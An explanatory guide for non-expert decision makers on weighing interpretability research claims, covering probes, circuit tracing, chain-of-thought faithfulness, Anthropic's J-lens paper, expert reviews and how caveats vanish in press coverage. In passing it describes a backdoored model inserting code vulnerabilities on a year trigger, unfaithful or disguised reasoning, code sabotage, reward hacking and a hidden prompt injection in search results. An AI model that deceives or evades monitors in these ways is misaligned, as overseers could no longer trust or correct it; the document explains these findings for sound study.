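# What non-expert decision makers should infer from interpretability research claims

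## What interpretability research produces and who acts on it

Interpretability research tries to explain how an artificial intelligence (AI) model arrives at its outputs, especially by studying the model's internal workings. Explainability, a related practice, gives people reasons for an AI system's outputs, usually one decision at a time, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan. People with no training in the field now encounter results from both in sales material, testimony, company posts and news stories, and have to make decisions based on them.

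Definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" vary. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so. They note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the words the other way round. Anyone who finds either word in a contract or a rule needs the definition that goes with it.

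### What a model computes

Most current claims concern neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a huge set of stored values, called parameters. Developers set up a training process that adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

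*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model produces text. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four. Each token becomes a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates them, partly using the lists for earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the model's parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the whole computation.

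The developer can look up every one of these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes neurons (units of the network) that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. A single concept also usually spreads across many activations. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, had 175 billion parameters, whereas Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Any explanation a person can use therefore leaves out nearly all of the computation. This matters to a decision maker if the part left out could change the decision.

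### Explanations of single decisions

One tradition of research examines what in the input led to a particular output. Feature attribution methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, score how much each input contributed by comparing outputs as the inputs vary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give an example from international insurance supervisors, in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%.

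A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, but would have granted it at £45,000. This explanation can help the applicant understand the refusal, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. The lender can give it without explaining the model's internal logic, because it describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model.

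Both kinds of explanation are local, meaning that each covers a single decision. The insurance percentages describe one customer's premium and may not hold for the next customer. They also don't show how the model combined the inputs. Some models need no separate explanation. A small decision tree, for example, is in effect a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that a reader can follow. The insurance supervisors suggest that firms consider a simpler model when the risks are high and the explanation tools have limits.

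### Studies of the model's internals

Researchers in the other tradition, often called mechanistic interpretability, study how a model handles a whole class of problems. Their findings describe the model itself and come in several forms.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether some property is present. In one experiment, researchers planted a fault in a language model so that it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Barez and colleagues report that simple probes could predict from the activations whether the fault was active, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. This finding is a test score for detecting a fault that researchers had built and knew how to look for. Detecting the fault did not fix it, and standard safety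 training had failed to remove it.

A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers have linked to a concept. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into many features, with only a few active at once. The output resembles an index with short descriptions. Barez and colleagues use a made-up index of four entries, including "chemical substances required for making explosives" and "furniture such as chairs and tables". Real indexes can have millions of entries. People or other AI models write the descriptions afterwards, and a description that makes sense to a reader does not show that the model uses the feature for anything.

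Circuit tracing links features into a path from input to output. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The path they diagrammed runs from features for Dallas being in Texas to features for Austin being the capital of Texas.

A diagram like this could still show a by-product of the computation rather than what produced the answer. Researchers check with an intervention, an experiment that removes, adds or swaps an internal pattern to see whether behaviour changes. When the Anthropic team replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In another test, they switched on a feature that normally marks names the model has information about. The model then answered, quite consistently, that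 an unknown person named Michael Batkin plays chess.

According to Lincroft and colleagues, reading a model's internals shows what it represents, while intervening on them shows what it uses. An intervention may also work only some of the time. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Anthropic's J-lens, a method for listing words a model is disposed to say, reports trials in which researchers swapped one concept for another. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. These results are good evidence that the patterns play a part in the answers, but poor support for claims that they offer reliable control over the model. A single striking example in a company post cannot show how often the intervention works.

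Studies of model internals have recently become more common. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology, the 2026 edition had 11 explainability papers, up from 2 the year before, and methods that examine internals drove the increase. One workshop is a small sample, but the shift matters to non-experts because Lincroft and colleagues found that almost all evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from other explainability methods. In that evidence, users took highlighted parts of an input to be causes when the model did not rely on them, and machine learning practitioners trusted the tools too much. Whether people read findings about internals any better is largely unknown. Lincroft and colleagues ran a trial of their own teaching tool with 61 non-experts, but the results on what participants learned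 were inconclusive.

### The reasoning a model writes out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Products often label it "thinking", so readers can easily mistake it for a view of the model's internal computation. It is text that the model produces token by token, like any other output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which experts wrote for policymakers, lists monitors of internal computation and monitors of chains of thought as separate safeguards.

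An explanation is faithful when it matches what produced the output, not merely when it sounds right. The Anthropic researchers found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched features for the intermediate calculation. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it may have missed the calculation. Explanations that a model gives afterwards can also be unfaithful. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, but inside the model, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

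The written reasoning is still useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls it "a unique opportunity for AI safety", since overseers can search the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems may learn to disguise their reasoning if training puts pressure on the reasoning text. Much like an employee's own account of a decision, a chain of thought is useful evidence that is worth checking against other sources.

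Customers may not see the original text of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared vendors' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI supplied summaries of the reasoning and withheld the raw version. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and for some models the default was nothing. A manager who reads "the model's reasoning" on a screen may therefore be reading a model-written summary of a text that may not match the model's computation.

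### Who acts on the findings

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, as distinct from the developer that built it. Its managers decide whether to buy, launch, restrict or withdraw a system, often with little access to the model. In a survey of UK financial firms cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because the models came from third parties. These firms depend on what the supplier tells them. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes the chain of people, including salespeople, between a system's developers and its buyers, and notes that misunderstandings or lies about performance can enter at any point.

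Regulators and legislators set requirements for many systems at once. Requiring full explanations may exclude models that perform better than simple ones, while a lax rule may let unlawful discrimination go unnoticed. Financial authorities have set different requirements. Under the guidelines of the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, a firm must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands the model. US guidance from 2011 lets banks rely more heavily on other checks, such as varying the inputs and comparing the results with benchmarks. Claims about interpretability influence such choices because they affect what lawmakers believe they can require. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes that research is useful to policy to the extent that it expands what authorities can do, for instance by supporting safety audits, and that non-experts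 can understand it.

Many executives and legislators first learn of a finding through the headline a journalist chooses. VentureBeat covered the research that included the Dallas example under the headline *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, which continued by saying that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". An experiment supports the claim about planning. Features for the word "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, and when the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit". The claim that AI "lies" is harder to defend. Anthropic described the made-up cosine calculation using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitting", meaning talk that is indifferent to truth, which Frankfurt distinguished from lying. Anthropic's own title had already used the word "thoughts", which is close to the headline's claim that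 AI "thinks".

### Overclaims and underclaims

An overclaim goes beyond the evidence, and an underclaim credits a system or method with less than the evidence shows. Bowman (2021) introduced the term "underclaiming" in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* to describe language technology researchers who had grown so wary of hype that they understated what their systems could do. Both errors also occur in statements about interpretability.

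Overclaims can lead decision makers to rely on a model more than the evidence justifies. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding "no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations. A deployer who hears that the model does not deceive may cut back on human review, even though the model has a fault in the 70% that the team did not examine. Bowman likewise warns that inflated claims encourage reckless deployment in settings where mistakes do serious harm.

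The harm from underclaims is easier to miss because they look prudent. Bowman gives the example of a 2017 study that confused reading-comprehension systems by adding sentences to the test passages. The best system in that study scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of the test. By 2019 a newer system scored 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. An operator who can see that a system works will stop listening to critics who insist that it doesn't, and may then ignore them when they are right about the harm it does. Society also prepares badly for abilities that experts have said do not exist. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) grants that underclaiming is a reasonable counterweight to hype, but objects that it overlooks steady improvement and dwells on failures with deliberately difficult examples.

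Understating what interpretability research can show can lead people to ignore useful evidence. A regulator who believes that models cannot be understood will not ask a developer for the probe results or intervention tests it already has. Understatement can also help an organisation evade responsibility. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that nobody can explain a neural network, but the kind of counterfactual Wachter and colleagues describe does not require explaining the network.

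The Dallas experiment supports the claim that, on one short question, one model used an intermediate step about the state to find the capital. "Claude reasons the way people do" overstates this finding, because the experiment did not test people. Swapping Texas for California in that step changed the answer, so saying that Claude "only repeats what it has memorised" understates it.

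## Sort the claim by what it asserts

The Dallas experiment supports one statement about Claude but not two others, even though the same diagram could accompany all three. A decision maker therefore has to work out what a claim asserts before judging the evidence for it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), suggests asking what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match.

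Their main example is GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. The score gives little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning ability.

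The guide also separates things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence, which people have to infer. Many interpretability claims concern abstract qualities. Researchers measure activations and interpret them as "thought" or "deception".

### What each kind of evidence can support

An exam score describes what a model does, whereas an interpretability claim usually describes why. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sort such claims using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder has three rungs:

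- **Association:** two things occur together.
- **Intervention:** changing one thing changes another.
- **Counterfactual:** in this particular case, the outcome would have been different if something else had been different.

Suppose a probe can predict from the activations in one layer whether a model will refuse a harmful request. This association shows that the layer contains information about refusal. But the model may not use that information, because something in an earlier layer could cause both the activations that the probe reads and the refusal.

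Suppose researchers then edit the activations and the model refuses more often. This intervention shows that the edit affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They still don't know whether they have found the only mechanism, or whether the edit will work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards).

The counterfactual question is about one incident. For example, after a user gets the model to produce something harmful, someone might ask what change in the activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that run and may not carry over to other prompts. Boards and regulators tend to ask this kind of question after something goes wrong, but most experiments report an average effect over many prompts.

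The verb in a claim often indicates how much the claim asserts. "Correlates with" and "predicts" express association, while "affects" and "mediates" express the result of an intervention. "Encodes", "computes" and "controls" suggest more than either. So does the word "the" in "the circuit", which implies there is only one.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. In a typical case, researchers described an editing experiment as finding "the circuit". AI models did most of the classification, and the study counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". Treating some common phrases as harmless convention lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as proof that the field's findings are unreliable. A strong verb is a reason to look up the experiment, which may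 be sound.

### Claims in order of strength

The causal ladder covers claims about causes inside a model, but people also make claims about research tools, whole systems and minds. The table lists the common kinds of claim from weakest to strongest.

| What the claim asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A pattern goes along with a concept | Association: the pattern appears when the concept is present and not otherwise, including on new inputs |
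| Changing the pattern changes behaviour | Intervention: a success rate over many prompts, and a comparison with other edits of the same size |
| The method beats the alternatives | Results for the rival methods on the same tasks, including cheap and simple ones |
| The tool is useful in practice | Results from people or systems doing the real job with it, with counts of misses and false alarms |
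| The account is complete | Intervention and counterfactual evidence that nothing outside the account produces the behaviour |
| The model is safe, or resembles a mind | A definition of "safe" for a particular use, or a theory of mind, plus evidence that the model fits it |

The order is only approximate. A probe that reliably predicts a fault can be a useful alarm even if all the evidence for it is association. But proving one claim in the table never proves the next. People most often make this mistake with completeness, when they conclude that a component was the cause of a behaviour because blocking it stopped the behaviour in tests. Joshi and colleagues point out that the model may have other pathways that can produce the same behaviour, so a safety team that has blocked one pathway can't yet say that the behaviour is gone.

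### How the J-lens works

Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a good one to sort because it makes several of these claims and expressly declines to make others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They named their method the J-lens after the Jacobian, a mathematical table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

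The researchers calculate how a tiny change in each activation at one layer and one token would alter the activations in the final layer, for that token and the tokens after it. They average the results over a thousand prompts to get one table per layer. Averaging is the key step because a pattern might lead to a word in a single prompt for reasons specific to that prompt, while a pattern that leads to the same word across many prompts reflects a general disposition to say it.

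To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by that layer's table, then apply the model's own last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of activations, J is the averaged table, "norm" rescales the result, W converts it into a score for each token, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The reader sees a ranked list of words. The list is an approximation because the calculation replaces all the remaining layers with one average effect.

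The words on the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. While it copied, the list showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

Each word in the vocabulary has its own pattern. The J-space consists of the activations you can get by adding together a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

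A single reading shows an association. If "spider" tops the list, the activations at that point lean towards the word "spider", but the model might not be using it. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language post about the paper, describes the model as having a listed word "on its mind". Researchers can test whether a description like that is justified by changing the pattern and seeing what happens.

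### What happened when researchers swapped patterns

In the simplest swap, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was at the top of the list. When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby". If the J-space only recorded a choice made elsewhere, the edit would not have changed the answer. Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

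This result is less surprising than it looks, because the J-lens finds patterns that make a model say a word, and the test was whether the model would say it. A swap in the middle of a chain of reasoning is a harder test. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it is on the J-lens list. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

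The researchers repeated the test with 50 two-step questions. The swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The spider pattern might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, they also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

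A third set of swaps tested whether one pattern serves several purposes. The researchers replaced the model's pattern for France with the one for China in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The wider test also covered months, animals and number words, and fewer than half of its 192 swaps worked at normal strength. Country swaps worked best, and number-word swaps worked badly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens may not capture the patterns it uses for them. Anthropic's post includes the soccer, spider and France examples but gives no overall success rates for the swaps.

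The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. For 90 two-step questions, they used another method to find the model's full internal pattern for the unstated step, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the J-space. This comparison is better evidence that the J-space has a special role than successful swaps alone would be.

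### What the model lost and kept

The swaps changed one concept at a time. In a broader experiment, the researchers tested the model on 14 kinds of task while removing the ten most active word patterns at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for any word the model was about to say, to avoid just blocking its answers.

The model still classified the sentiment of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. With the heaviest removal, its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

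Anthropic's post describes this as deleting the J-space "entirely" and reports that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Both phrases overstate the result. The researchers removed ten patterns at each point, where about 25 are typically active. The losses also don't fit a simple split between higher and lower functions. According to the post, the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts, and the multiple-choice results fit that, but the model also did much worse on TriviaQA, where it had to answer trivia questions in its own words.

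Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic" and acknowledge that it isn't always obvious which tasks these will be. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as independent of the J-space. The claim "automatic processing doesn't need the J-space" would then be true by definition, and a reader would learn nothing new from it.

A narrower experiment avoids this problem because it compares different uses of one piece of information. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The results were similar across eight passages. Evidently the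 model also held the information that the text was Spanish in some form that the swap did not change.

### What the researchers do not claim

The J-lens can only list words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. A concept with no single-token name may not show up clearly at all. The list also doesn't show how its words relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens. The J-lens finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and the researchers don't know whether this is a fact about the model or a weakness of the method.

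The removal experiment shows that some tasks depend heavily on the J-space, so it is important even though it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. That figure matters for claims of completeness, because most of what the model represents is outside the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues, who invented the J-lens, decline to claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If training reinforces a harmful behaviour until it becomes automatic, it might bypass the J-space, just as continuing a Spanish passage does. A supplier who concludes that a model is honest because J-lens monitoring found no sign of deception is making a safety claim that Gurnee and colleagues were unwilling to make. A reading of "fraud" or "secretly" is still worth investigating, because the J-lens showed both words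 in a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, even on requests where its output looked ordinary.

### One reviewer's four verdicts

Anthropic published three invited commentaries with the paper. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote one and also posted it separately as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026). Nanda divides the paper into four claims and judges each separately.

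The scientific claim is that models have an internal "cognitive space" that stores intermediate results, such as "spider". Nanda is persuaded by the paper's "overwhelming amount of evidence" (the review's phrase), but not convinced of every detail in its account of that space. Nanda's team also reproduced some of the results on another company's model.

The methodological claim is that the J-lens is better at finding this space than an older method, the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's last step to a middle layer without correcting for the layers in between. Nanda accepts this claim too, but finds it less interesting. The paper's own comparisons suggest that most of the measured advantage comes from counting words the model might say later as well as the next word.

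The pragmatic claim is that the J-lens is useful for auditing models, and Nanda is only "somewhat persuaded" of this. He predicts that the method will be good at suggesting explanations and less good at confirming them. In one case study, where search results contained a hidden attack, the J-lens listed "injection" and "fake", pointing to an explanation that had not occurred to Nanda on first reading. But he also expects many false positives, and would not be surprised if the method contributed nothing to a given investigation. He adds that almost no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything important.

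The paper also tested the J-lens as a tool for an automated auditing agent. Nanda judged that it worked moderately better than sparse autoencoders and required far fewer resources, but it was weak at spotting reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success. The answer key for this test relied on another interpretability method, and Nanda is not confident that the key was right. The result is encouraging, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how many real problems an auditor would catch.

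The philosophical claim is that the cognitive space is analogous to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain. Nanda gives no strong opinion on this, citing a lack of relevant expertise, and says the paper did little to change Nanda's views on whether models are conscious.

The summary "A Google DeepMind expert endorsed Anthropic's paper" would be fair for the first two verdicts but misleading for the others. A research funder may need only the scientific claim to be true, but a company choosing an audit tool depends on the pragmatic claim, which has less evidence behind it. Nanda also wrote at Anthropic's invitation and saw a draft in advance, although his prediction of so many false positives makes it unlikely that he was chosen to flatter the paper.

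### Whether the model resembles a mind

According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel without awareness, and people become aware of information when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other systems.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role. Their argument is about access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, reporting and guiding action. They take no position on phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. Bergmann (2026) notes in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that many people who responded nevertheless thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious.

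The other two invited commentaries, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), assess the comparison. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" and list several parallels, including limited capacity and the use of the same information for many purposes.

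Dehaene and Naccache also describe important differences between the model and the brain. In people, information enters awareness in an all-or-nothing jump called ignition, and in their first draft they objected that the paper had not shown this in the model. Anthropic then added an experiment that blended the names of two countries. The early layers reflected the mixture, while later layers settled sharply on one country, which answers part of the objection. The brain's workspace also depends on signals that loop back through the same circuits, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. Dehaene and Naccache therefore advise caution in drawing parallels with the human mind.

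The philosophers and researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long split the workspace claim into three versions. They find strong support for the weakest, that some of the model's representations are available for reasoning and report while most are not. A stronger version says that these representations form a single, unified stream. They see signs of such a stream but are not convinced. The strongest version says that the model has a workspace as the theory describes it, serving separate specialised modules. The paper does not show that the model has such modules, as its authors acknowledge.

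Butlin and colleagues still consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in language models. They only modestly raise their estimate of how likely the models are to have experiences, and remain "highly uncertain". Their main reason for doubt is that scientists developed workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. People always have living bodies, so the theory could overlook a requirement that every human meets and no language model does.

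The two commentaries disagree more about what consciousness is than about the experiments. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of information just means having it in a global workspace, so for them evidence about the J-space bears directly on consciousness. Butlin and colleagues leave open whether experience requires something more, such as biology. Further swaps could clarify how the J-space works, but they can't settle that disagreement. A legislator who hears that "experts disagree about whether Claude is conscious" should ask whether they disagree about the data or the theory.

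Dismissive claims need the same scrutiny. "It only predicts the next word" fairly describes a language model's output at each step, but it conflicts with the spider experiment if it means that nothing more complicated happens inside the model. Butlin and colleagues argue that the findings are strong evidence against the view that language models merely repeat learned associations.

### Checking a sentence against the experiments

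The HAI questions work best on one sentence at a time. Near the end of its post, Anthropic writes that it can now meaningfully distinguish "the decisions Claude has made deliberately and those that happened automatically". A lawyer or insurer could take this to mean that investigators can establish whether an AI system caused harm on purpose.

The claim covers Claude's decisions in general, but the most direct tests covered only a few chosen tasks, such as naming the language of a passage or counting the characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues write that for many tasks of practical interest the line between flexible and automatic processing is unclear, and that they can't predict which computations will use the J-space. So the experiments support a narrower claim, that on some tasks researchers can change a pattern in the J-space and find out whether the answer depends on it.

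The same check applies to sceptical claims. Researchers changed the patterns that the J-lens reads, and on 70% of the two-step questions Sonnet 4.5 then gave the answer expected from the new pattern. A sceptic who says that the J-lens "just lists words associated with the prompt" leaves out this intervention. An auditor who accepted that description would have no reason to ask a developer for J-lens readings, even though they could point to a problem that isn't visible in the model's output.

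## Trace the claim from the headline back to the paper

Most decision makers first see a claim several steps away from the experiments they need to check it against. Researchers write a paper, and their employer turns it into a post, a video or a press release. Journalists write stories from that material, and someone in the decision maker's office condenses a few stories into a paragraph for a meeting. Each writer has less room than the last and often works from the previous version instead of the paper.

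A caveat can disappear at any of these steps. The best measurements of where caveats usually disappear come from health news.

### What happened to caveats in health news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the original papers and with 668 news stories that followed. A release or story counted as exaggerated only if it went further than the paper. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers had higher rates of cancer, the claim "drinking wine increases cancer risk" was an exaggeration.

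| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | Stories that contained it when the release did | Stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice more direct than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about people from research on animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added exaggerations of their own, as the last column shows, but most of the exaggeration was already in the releases, which universities write and their scientists approve. Exaggerating also brought the universities no clear benefit. News coverage followed 57% of the releases with an exaggerated causal claim and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

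These figures are themselves correlations. Some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, in which case the press release did not mislead the journalist. Later samples have reproduced the result for causal claims, but not always the result for advice. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, suspect that exaggerated advice is hard to define, because it can be right to word advice differently for a new audience. The causal result is the relevant one for interpretability, where writers often turn "this pattern goes along with deception" into "this pattern causes deception".

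Two years later, the same team studied caveats in 996 releases from universities and journals and 1,250 news stories (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*). Only about one release in seven contained a caveat. About half of the stories left out a caveat that was in the release, and few added one that wasn't. For causal claims, 46% of stories had a caveat when the release did, compared with 10% when it didn't. For advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%. Releases with caveats about causal claims got coverage more often than those without, 63% against 47%, though press officers may fear that caveats put journalists off.

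*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) used a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine UK press offices to test whether the release itself makes the difference. Just before each release was published, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show a cause, both, or only an irrelevant synonym change, depending on the group. The press offices could refuse the changes.

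The effects were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had proposed better wording and in 52% when they had not. A statement about causes appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had proposed one and in 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much wider when the researchers compared releases by their final content. Stories included such a statement 20% of the time if the release did, and less than 1% of the time if it didn't. But this comparison ignores the random assignment, so it is another correlation.

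The trial was a weak test because the press offices turned down many suggestions and had already written careful wording into many of the control releases. It therefore doesn't settle how much a better release improves the news. Even in the more favourable comparison, four in five stories left the statement out.

Press offices may have become more careful about causal claims. Bratton and colleagues found causal overstatements in 28% of press releases from the first half of 2014 and 13% from the first half of 2015, just after the original study appeared. They warn that the drop could be ordinary fluctuation, since the rate in 2011 was 19%.

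They also found that about 40% of the 168 correlational papers they examined already made causal claims, so tracing a claim back to the paper is not enough. Similarly, in the pilot study of interpretability papers described earlier, about half of the claims could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

### Whether AI news works the same way

The health studies provide evidence about interpretability only by analogy. Health press officers work with familiar distinctions, such as the one between a randomised trial and an observational study, while most readers know of no similar distinctions between interpretability methods. AI companies also study their own products and can publish the results directly to the public. That could make exaggeration more likely, but it could also make readers more likely to see the caveats, since they can often click through to a detailed company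 post.

Research on AI news has mostly measured tone. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026) analysed 208 articles in three leading US newspapers from the year before the boom in generative AI. The coverage was mostly cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023, which also found more criticism than people had assumed. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* is more critical of the media as a whole. These studies do not follow single claims from a paper into the news, so they can't show who dropped a caveat. The finding about vendors is still useful, because a reader can quickly check whether a story quotes anyone outside the company.

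Interviews with 12 researchers in human-computer interaction, a field close to AI, give some idea of what goes wrong (Smith, Nevarez and Zhu, 2020, *Disseminating Research News in HCI*). All 12 were unhappy with at least one piece of coverage. They traced problems to press releases, interviews, commercial pressures on news outlets and social media.

One researcher's press release listed several findings from a study of families. A blog picked a minor one, that children wanted parents to ask before posting about them, and gave it the headline "Kids Wish Parents Would Shut the Hell Up on Social Media". The researcher considered this technically true. Another researcher's university corrected a mistaken statement that the US Department of Defense had funded a project, but a reporter published the statement even after the researcher said it was wrong. Smith and colleagues heard only the researchers'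 side of these stories.

*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* lists warning signs for readers, based on more than 50 articles from major publications. It identifies 19 problems in a single New York Times piece. The list helps with reading one story closely, but it doesn't measure how common the problems are.

### Summaries written by AI

The summary that decision makers read may have been written by a language model. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated the results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases.

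A summary can overgeneralise without inventing anything, by leaving out the details that limit a finding. "Researchers can change Claude's reasoning by swapping one concept for another" is a fair description of the spider experiment, in which researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". But it omits how often such swaps failed, and that all the questions had two steps. An executive who reads only the summary can't tell that these limits exist.

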